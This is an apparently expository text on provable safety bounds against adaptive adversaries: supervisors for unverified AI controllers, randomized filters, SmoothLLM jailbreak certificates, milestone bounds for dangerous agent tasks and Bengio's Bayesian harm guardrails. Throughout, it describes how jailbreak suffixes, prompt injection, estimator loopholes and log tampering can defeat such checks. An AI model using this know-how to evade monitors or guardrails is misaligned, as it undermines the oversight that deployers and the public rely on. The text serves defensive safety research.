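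The method finds attacks by searching step by step for more damaging probabilities. This kind of search can stop at an attack that is more damaging than similar attacks but not the most damaging overall. The damage it finds is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could do, but a guarantee needs an upper limit. Oakley and colleagues also show that, for many properties, checking a stated limit is equivalent to a known problem about chains whose probabilities lie within intervals. A complete solution to that problem would give an upper limit.

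This attacker is also simpler than a player in a game, because they choose one altered chain and keep it whatever happens during a session. If the attacker can readjust the probabilities at each step, the analyst should model the adjustments as moves in a game.

### A safeguard around an unverified controller

Often nobody can analyse an AI controller well enough to fix its policy in a model. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, leave the controller unverified and build a safeguard around it. A *safety advisor*, computed in advance by solving a game, always has a fallback action ready. A *supervisor* decides whether to allow each action the controller proposes.

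The designer first sets η, the highest acceptable probability of violating the safety rule over the whole run. At each step, the supervisor computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation if it accepts the proposed action and the safety advisor takes over immediately afterwards. This bound covers the worst moves the opponent could make. If the bound is at most η, the supervisor accepts the action. Otherwise, it uses the advisor's action.

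The calculation includes the risk from earlier steps, so the controller can't take small risks that each look acceptable but together exceed η. Zhong and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation is at most η whatever strategy the opponent uses. However, the designer can't set η arbitrarily low, because the guarantee can be no stronger than what the safety advisor achieves alone.

They tested the method on a small quadrotor helicopter that follows a ground vehicle. The helicopter has to stay within half a metre of the vehicle along each of two axes for one minute, with a decision every tenth of a second. The vehicle is the opponent, and it can accelerate at up to 0.6 metres per second squared in either direction along each axis. The target was η = 0.01 for each axis.

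In 100,000 simulated runs, the helicopter obeyed the rule every time with the safeguard and never without it. The supervisor accepted about 70% of the controller's actions. But both the controller and the vehicle picked their actions at random, so the result shows that the safeguard can keep a very bad controller from breaking the rule when its opponent isn't trying to cause a failure. The claim about a deliberate opponent rests on the proof.

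Zhong and colleagues used an AI controller only in experiments with the physical helicopter. The helicopter left the permitted area without the safeguard and stayed inside with it. They report no success rate for these flights. The supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the controller's actions along one axis and 8% along the other, so the fallback did almost all of the flying. The controller had performed better in simulation, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the training model and the real helicopter. The checks took about four milliseconds, well within the tenth of a second available.

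The method assumes that the opponent may know the system's current action before replying. This is cautious, and for a helicopter it may weaken the guarantee only slightly. But in the two-channel game it would give a leak probability of 1, because the attacker would see which channel the gateway was inspecting.

### Size, hidden information and outside influence

The number of states grows quickly as a model includes more detail. If the gateway tracks whether the assistant has opened each of 20 files, the model needs more than a million states for that alone, and for 30 files, more than a billion. Kwiatkowska and colleagues store turn-based games as compact diagrams that merge repeated parts, and found this faster in a number of cases. According to Parker, it is unclear how to extend this approach to concurrent games, because the small game in each state requires a linear program that does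 not fit this form of storage.

A company can shrink the model by grouping states, for example by recording only whether the assistant has opened any confidential file. The grouping must not underestimate the attacker. If it merges a dangerous state with a safe one and averages their probabilities, an attacker who can steer towards the dangerous state will do better than the model predicts.

The standard methods also assume that both players know the current state. The mail gateway often lacks this information. It can't detect a confidential file in a format the filter misses, or a planted instruction in an email the assistant read an hour ago. If the model includes these facts in the state and lets the gateway act on them, the computed value may be too low, because no real gateway could follow the resulting policy. Parker notes that researchers have made steady progress on hidden information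 in Markov decision processes but have done much less work on it in stochastic games.

Finally, the attacker must not be able to influence the probabilities that remain in the game. The value of 0.357 assumes that the gateway catches 90% of attempts on the inspected channel and that half of the attempts on the other channel fail. The table shows what happens if the attacker can change these figures while the gateway keeps tossing its coin.

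| What the attacker can do | Catch probability | Leak probability on the other channel | Probability that the game ends in a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| Disguise files from the inspection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Make every uninspected attempt succeed | 0.9 | 1 | 0.526 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Evade every inspection | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An analyst who suspects that the attacker can disguise files should add disguise to the game as an attacker action, with the lowest catch probability the company can justify. The probability for the gateway's coin flip is easier to justify, because the company flips the coin itself and can keep the result secret until the attacker has chosen a channel.

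## Probability bounds that hold against an adaptive party

The gateway's coin toss works because the attacker has to pick a channel without knowing how the coin landed. Similarly, any probability bound can hold against an adaptive party only if it holds given everything that party knows when it chooses.

Let h be everything the party knows at some moment, including the history it has seen and anything it has learned about the system elsewhere. Let a be the action it takes next. The condition is

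Pr(failure at this step | h, a) ≤ ε, for every h and every a.

A strategy only determines how often each combination of h and a occurs. The failure probability under any strategy is therefore an average of values that are each at most ε, so it is at most ε. Over n steps, the chance of at least one failure is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the party learns from every step.

The original mail filter fails this condition because the probability is 1 when a is the missed type. Solko-Breslin and colleagues need a condition like this when they assume that an attacker cannot change how often a tool fails.

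### Hash tables and secret keys

Programmers had the same problem with hash tables, which programs use to store items and find them again quickly. A *hash function* turns each item into a slot number. Items in the same slot form a list, which the program searches one item at a time. Storing 10,000 items in 10,000 slots takes about 5,000 comparisons if the items spread out as if at random, but about 50 million if they all land in one slot.

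When the hash function is fixed and public, anyone can work out in advance which items share a slot. Security researchers showed that a sender could use such items to keep a web server busy with very little traffic. The estimate of the table's average speed was still correct for ordinary data, but it did not apply to items chosen to share a slot.

The fix was to mix a secret random key into the hash function. With a suitable function, a randomly chosen key puts any two given items in the same slot with probability about 1 in 10,000. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 items, so the expected number of comparisons is again about 5,000. This holds for any items a sender picks without information about the key, because the average is now over keys, which the program controls, rather than over the sender's data.

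### What the sender can observe

An *oblivious adversary* must fix every input in advance. It may know the algorithm but cannot see the algorithm's random draws or anything that reveals them. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each input after seeing how the system responded to earlier ones.

A random hash key that the program never changes may protect it only against an oblivious adversary. If items that share a slot take slightly longer to store, a sender who times the replies can gradually find such items and send them all together. Programmers can use hash functions whose behaviour reveals little about the key, or have the program draw a new key when one slot gets too full.

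The distinction matters just as much for a mail filter that always misses one randomly chosen type of message out of 1,000. The table shows how many of 1,000 confidential messages such a filter leaks on average.

| How the filter draws its blind spot | Sender plans all messages in advance | Sender uses what they observe |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly, once a day | 1 | About 500 |
| Secretly, for each message | 1 | 1 |
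| For each message, but the sender can see the draw | 1 | 1,000 |

The original filter has the same figure, about 500, when the sender doesn't know the missed type but can see which messages arrive. If the random number generator were predictable, the last row would apply to the company.

### Limiting the number of tries

Redrawing the blind spot limits the risk of each message but not the number of messages. Suppose the filter secretly redraws its blind spot after the sender has chosen each message, and the company locks the sender's account with probability 0.05 whenever the filter blocks one. Let v be the probability that a sender who keeps trying gets a file out before the lock. Then

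v = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.95v

which gives v ≈ 0.0196. The order of the types makes no difference, and neither does anything the sender has learned from earlier messages. A sender who gives up early has a lower chance.

With the same lock, the original filter would do almost as well against a sender who knows nothing about its blind spot. That sender would succeed with probability 0.0200 by trying each type once. But a sender who knows the missed type would succeed with probability 1 against the original filter and 0.0196 against the filter that redraws, because the secret draw makes outside knowledge useless.

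The lock has to be as reliable as the draw. If a sender can write messages that the filter blocks but that never trigger the lock, the 0.95 becomes 1 and a leak is eventually certain. The bound also covers only one account, and a sender with 35 accounts has about a 50% chance of getting a file out.

A real filter is harder to randomise, because its blind spots are whatever it fails to recognise. The company could keep ten different filters and pick one at random for each message. A type of message that only one filter misses would get out with probability 0.1, but a type that all ten miss would get out every time. The bound on the probability of a message getting out is the largest share of the filters that any single message can get past, and the company can't test every message to find that share.

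### Random changes to a prompt

A defence can also randomise the message instead of the filter. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues published in 2023, does this to protect language models from jailbreaks. Some automated jailbreaks append a string of odd characters to a harmful request, and changing a few of those characters often makes the attack fail. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority.

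SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that the attacker's suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. The attack's success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and did not drop to zero.

They therefore propose a weaker assumption. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy is safe. Then

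α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k of the changes fall in the suffix).

The copies receive independent changes, so the binomial distribution gives the probability that at least half of them are safe.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate with the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of suffix characters changed. The fitted rate is below 0.05 at k = 6. At least six of the 24 changes fall in the suffix with probability 0.978, so α, the probability that the attack fails on a single altered copy, is at least 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.929. With ten copies, the computed probability of a successful defence is above 99.99%, which exceeds the required 95%.

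The estimate of ε is the weak point, because the certificate requires an ε that holds for the suffix the attacker uses, while the fitted curve is an average over many attacks. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any number of changes and the rest always fail. The average is still 0.05, but an attacker who finds one of the robust suffixes succeeds every time, because it survives in all ten copies and voting can't filter it out. A small group of such suffixes could explain why the fitted curve levels off at 0.013.

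The certificate assumes that the attacker can't see the random seeds or adjust the suffix to the altered copies during a run. A company can enforce this assumption by keeping its seeds secret. But it can't stop an attacker from testing many suffixes on a downloaded open model with other seeds and keeping the ones that still work despite the alterations.

### Attacks of a different form

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested attacks that have no fragile suffix. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models. The prompts were fluent, often written as role play or a hypothetical scenario, so that the harmful content was in the meaning of the whole text. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the pattern they expected if each defence's assumption failed.

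Two of the six defences, SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, have certificates for altered prompts. Erase-and-Check deletes pieces of different lengths from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If the attack is a suffix within the permitted length, one of the deletions leaves only the harmful request, which the filter may recognise.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
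| None | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.16% |

The rate for Erase-and-Check was the same at all three deletion lengths, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted. With SmoothLLM, 11 more attacks succeeded among 600 conversations, which could easily be chance. The result is good evidence that SmoothLLM didn't help against these prompts, but weak evidence that it made things worse. One model, Phi-4, went from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, but this was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for that.

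The averages also depend heavily on two models, since the other four refused every prompt even with no defence. The attackers did not adapt. They used prompts that were already public and that nobody had tuned to a particular defence. An attacker who did tune prompts would have at least these to start from.

This doesn't contradict the mathematics of the certificates, which don't cover attacks outside their assumptions. Secret randomness works better for hash tables because their bound covers any items chosen without information about the key, whereas the smoothing certificate covers only fragile prompts and the attacker decides whether to send one.

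### Limits on success at every step

A designer can sometimes limit an adaptive party without randomising anything, by showing that each step of a harmful task has a low chance of success whatever happened before. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this for an AI agent attempting a dangerous task with several milestones. The agent is the adaptive party, and it may remember earlier attempts, change its approach or take advice from a user.

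A theft from the mail company could have the same structure. An attacker might have to get the assistant to follow a planted instruction, open a confidential file and copy it into a message, and then get the message past the filter.

Their bound requires three conditions:

- The agent has to pass the milestones in order, with no other route. A failure sends it back to its last checkpoint and erases any progress since then.
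- Every attempt at a milestone uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
- After every complete history, the next attempt at milestone i succeeds with probability at most pᵢ.

Under these conditions, no agent is more likely to finish than one whose attempts succeed independently with exactly these probabilities. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove this by *backward induction*, working from the end of the budget to the beginning.

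With no attempts left, the agent can't make any more progress, so the claim is true. Suppose it is also true with R − 1 attempts left, and consider an agent with R left. If its next attempt succeeds with probability a, its chance of finishing is at most

a × (chance after a success) + (1 − a) × (chance after a failure)

where both chances are those of the independent agent with R − 1 attempts left. Being further along never lowers the chance of finishing, so the expression rises with a. Since a is at most pᵢ, the highest possible result is what the independent agent gets with R attempts.

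For example, suppose an agent has three attempts to pass two milestones, its chance of success on each attempt is at most 0.1, and it keeps its progress after a failure. If the first attempt succeeds, the agent needs one more success in two attempts, which has probability at most 0.19. If the first fails, both remaining attempts must succeed, which has probability at most 0.01. The overall bound is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028. This bound holds even if the agent learns from earlier attempts, as long as what it learns never raises its chance of success on the next attempt above 0.1.

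### A hidden common cause

The third condition is much stronger than a limit on the average success rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with an example that has two milestones and two attempts, where the agent again keeps its progress. A hidden variable is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. Every attempt succeeds if the variable is 1 and fails if it is 0.

Testing each milestone in a separate campaign would show a success rate of r for each. If the two attempts were independent, the probability of completing the whole task would be r². The real probability is r, because the attempts succeed or fail together.

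At the mail company, the hidden variable could be a monitoring system that is down one day in ten. An attacker whose first step works learns that the monitoring is probably down and that the next step will work too. Each step still has an average success probability of 0.1, but after the first step succeeds, the next step's success probability is 1.

### From failed tests to a number of attempts

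Evaluators can estimate the limits by starting an agent at each milestone and counting how often it gets past. If it never does, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the result a clean sheet. Their example comes from tests of Gemini 1.0 that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. The agent failed all ten tests at each of a task's four milestones. The question is how many attempts this record supports if the probability of completing the task must be at most 1/100, at 97.5% confidence.

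If the agent passed each milestone with probability p, all 40 tests would fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.088. Unequal probabilities can also be consistent with 40 failures, but the product of the four milestone probabilities is highest when they are equal.

Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs four successes in a row. Within B attempts, a run of four can start in B − 3 places, and each run succeeds with probability at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which is below 1/100 for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises this limit to 185.

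If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come at any time, and the same record supports only 10 attempts. The table shows the chance of completing the task when p is 0.088 at every milestone.

| Attempts | Failure erases all progress | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 11 | At most 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 169 | At most 1.0% | Over 99.9% |

Here, an attempt is one try at one milestone, not a complete run through the task. An evaluator who reports only "40 failures in 40 tests" leaves out the fact that matters most for a long campaign.

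The mail company can reduce risk by closing the session and clearing the assistant's memory after each blocked message, since an attacker may then have to start again from the first step. This helps only if the attacker's progress was stored in the session. An attacker who has learned which wording gets the assistant to open a file still has that knowledge after the reset.

Erasing progress also greatly reduces the number of tests needed to certify a large budget of attempts. For a task with four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that supporting a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failed tests if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps it.

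With checkpoints between milestones, some milestones need far more testing than others. If each attempt at a milestone succeeds with probability 0.1, an agent needs about 10 attempts to pass a single milestone between two checkpoints, but about 1,100 to pass three in a row without a checkpoint. If the agent has a budget of 100 attempts, the single milestone hardly slows it down, so nearly all the tests should go to the other three.

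### What the tests leave open

All of these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, which is that the success probabilities in the tests are at least as high as those in deployment, after every possible history. The tests do not check this assumption.

It could be false in several ways. Evaluators prepare the starting state for each milestone, while an agent that gets there by itself may bring useful notes or files. The agent may also improve with practice or find a route that skips a milestone, and one hidden cause may affect many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a report by Højmark and colleagues that estimates based on milestones can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. They present their figures for the Gemini record as a conditional calculation and make no claim about the safety of those models.

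The agent's ability to improve with practice is the hardest of these problems for a test record in which it never succeeded. If each test starts the agent afresh, even a thousand failures show only how it performs without experience. Evaluators could let the agent practise before the tests, or start the tests from states it had reached by itself. This would make the assumption more plausible, but they still couldn't test every history.

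### A separate bound for each action

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio describes current safety tests as spot checks, which may miss a dangerous system because attackers, or an AI that is out of control, can do things the tests did not cover. He suggests estimating the risk of each action just before the system takes it, and rejecting the action if the risk is too high. If such an estimate were a valid upper bound in every context, it would hold even in contexts chosen by an adversary.

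*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) works out when a bound like this is possible. The method starts with a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a *prior* weight, which is its plausibility before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then uses the data to update this to a *posterior* weight, so theories that predicted the data well gain weight. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for every possible action.

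The simplest estimate of the risk is the average of these probabilities, weighted by plausibility, but this isn't a safe bound. Suppose the company knows that its mail filter misses one of 1,000 message types but doesn't know which. It has 1,000 equally plausible theories: "the filter misses type 1", "the filter misses type 2" and so on. For a message of type 7, the average risk of a leak is 1/1,000, but if theory 7 is true, a leak is certain.

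A cautious guardrail uses the highest risk among the plausible theories. It blocks type 7 until a test rules out theory 7 by showing that the filter catches that type. After tests of 999 types without a leak, only one theory is left, and the guardrail blocks only the type that the filter misses. An attacker who knows the blind spot gains nothing at any point. At the start, however, the guardrail blocks every confidential message, including those that the company has a good reason to send.

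Bengio and colleagues give a precise rule for which theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set forever. The highest risk in the set is then an upper bound on the true risk, at every moment and for every action. In the mail example, the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001, so with δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005. All 1,000 theories pass this test at the start.

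The proof relies on a limit on how much posterior weight the true theory can lose. If the data come from that theory, the reciprocal of its weight never rises on average. The chance that its weight ever falls below 5% of its starting value is therefore at most 5%. The data don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. This matters because an adaptive party's earlier actions may have affected everything the guardrail has seen.

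Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data from a fixed distribution. With such data, the true theory eventually outweighs all others, so the guardrail can look for a single theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. The result guarantees that the bound holds given enough data, but does not specify how much. Bengio and colleagues consider the assumption of independent data unrealistic.

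### If the true theory is missing

The guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior weight. Suppose the filter misses two types, 3 and 8, but the company's list includes only theories in which it misses exactly one. Once a message of type 3 leaks, only theory 3 fits the data, so the guardrail blocks type 3 and treats type 8 as safe. More data would not correct this mistake until a message of type 8 also leaked, and then no theory on the list would fit.

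A broader list would avoid this error, but the prior weight is then spread over more theories. The true theory tends to start with less weight, so α has to be smaller and the guardrail has to account for a larger number of pessimistic theories. Data may never rule some of these out. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

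A small simulated game illustrates the trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions to earn rewards, but an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, few enough to calculate every posterior weight exactly. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions happened often. For actions that caused an explosion half the time, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk.

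The agent in this game pursued high rewards, which also caused the explosions, so its aim conflicted with safety. But it did not search for mistakes in the guardrail, and because the calculations were exact, there were no numerical errors to find.

The set of plausible theories can help prevent one kind of manipulation. Suppose the company learns about leaks only from a log. As long as the log works, a theory about real leaks and a theory about recorded leaks fit the data equally well, so both stay in the set if α is small enough. If the theory about real leaks counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A guardrail that used only the most plausible theory might let it through.

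### When the system has to learn the estimate

Calculating exact posterior weights takes far too much computation for any realistic list of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but leave open how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

A guardrail that relies on an estimate of the bound can fail even if the estimator's average error is low. Suppose the estimator is accurate except for one action in a million, which is dangerous but rated as safe. An agent that proposes actions at random will rarely hit one of these, but a search through three million random candidates has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the dangerous actions also bring high rewards, an agent that picks the highest-reward action the guardrail allows will tend to choose them. Unlike the exact bound, which covers every action,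 the estimator's test score applies only to actions like those in the test.

More computation could bring the estimates closer to the true posterior. Bengio considers this an advantage of the approach, since better computers would make the guardrail safer. But the agent can also use more computation to search for errors, so the guardrail has to improve faster than the search.

A follow-up paper deals with a different danger, which is that training might produce an estimator that itself steers events towards harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose never rewarding the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Their main result has the form

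Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Like the rule for shifts in mail traffic, this bound multiplies by a factor, and it has the same weakness that someone has to justify the factor. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but does not measure them for a real system.

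Its guarantee is also relative to the Bayesian posterior. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can miss it. The paper explicitly leaves out adversarial queries, prompt injection and misuse by people, so an outside agent might still exploit the predictor.

### World models in guaranteed safe AI

The harm bound belongs to a wider programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call *guaranteed safe AI*. Its authors include Bengio, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro, whose proposals for provably safe machines Dickson criticised. A system in this programme has three parts besides the AI itself:

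- A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

In the harm bound, the weighted theories are the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the guardrail that checks each action is the verifier.

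Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, followed by models that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The mail gateway's hard rule comes close to this level, because checking it doesn't require predicting what a sender will do.

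People are especially hard to model because they adapt to the systems around them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles without trouble. Its safety record may stop applying if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A model that gives human behaviour fixed probabilities would miss this change.

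Dalrymple and colleagues suggest *nondeterminism* instead, which treats people's behaviour like the open choices in a Markov decision process. The world model lists the ways each person might behave, and the verifier has to check the specification for all of them. The modeller doesn't need to know how likely aggressive driving is, but has to include it. A larger set of behaviours gives a safer bound but may make it impossible to prove anything useful. They therefore allow one model to describe sensors and other equipment precisely and people much more loosely.

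Critics may object that the world is too complicated for any such model to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety argument relies on some assumptions about the world. They add that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weakened by the fact that an attacker needs a good model of only one route to a leak, while the company's model has to cover every route.

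A safety proof can allow for errors in its model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only about 37%. If someone in the environment can choose when and where to act, the probability of error must also be at most ε given what that person knows.
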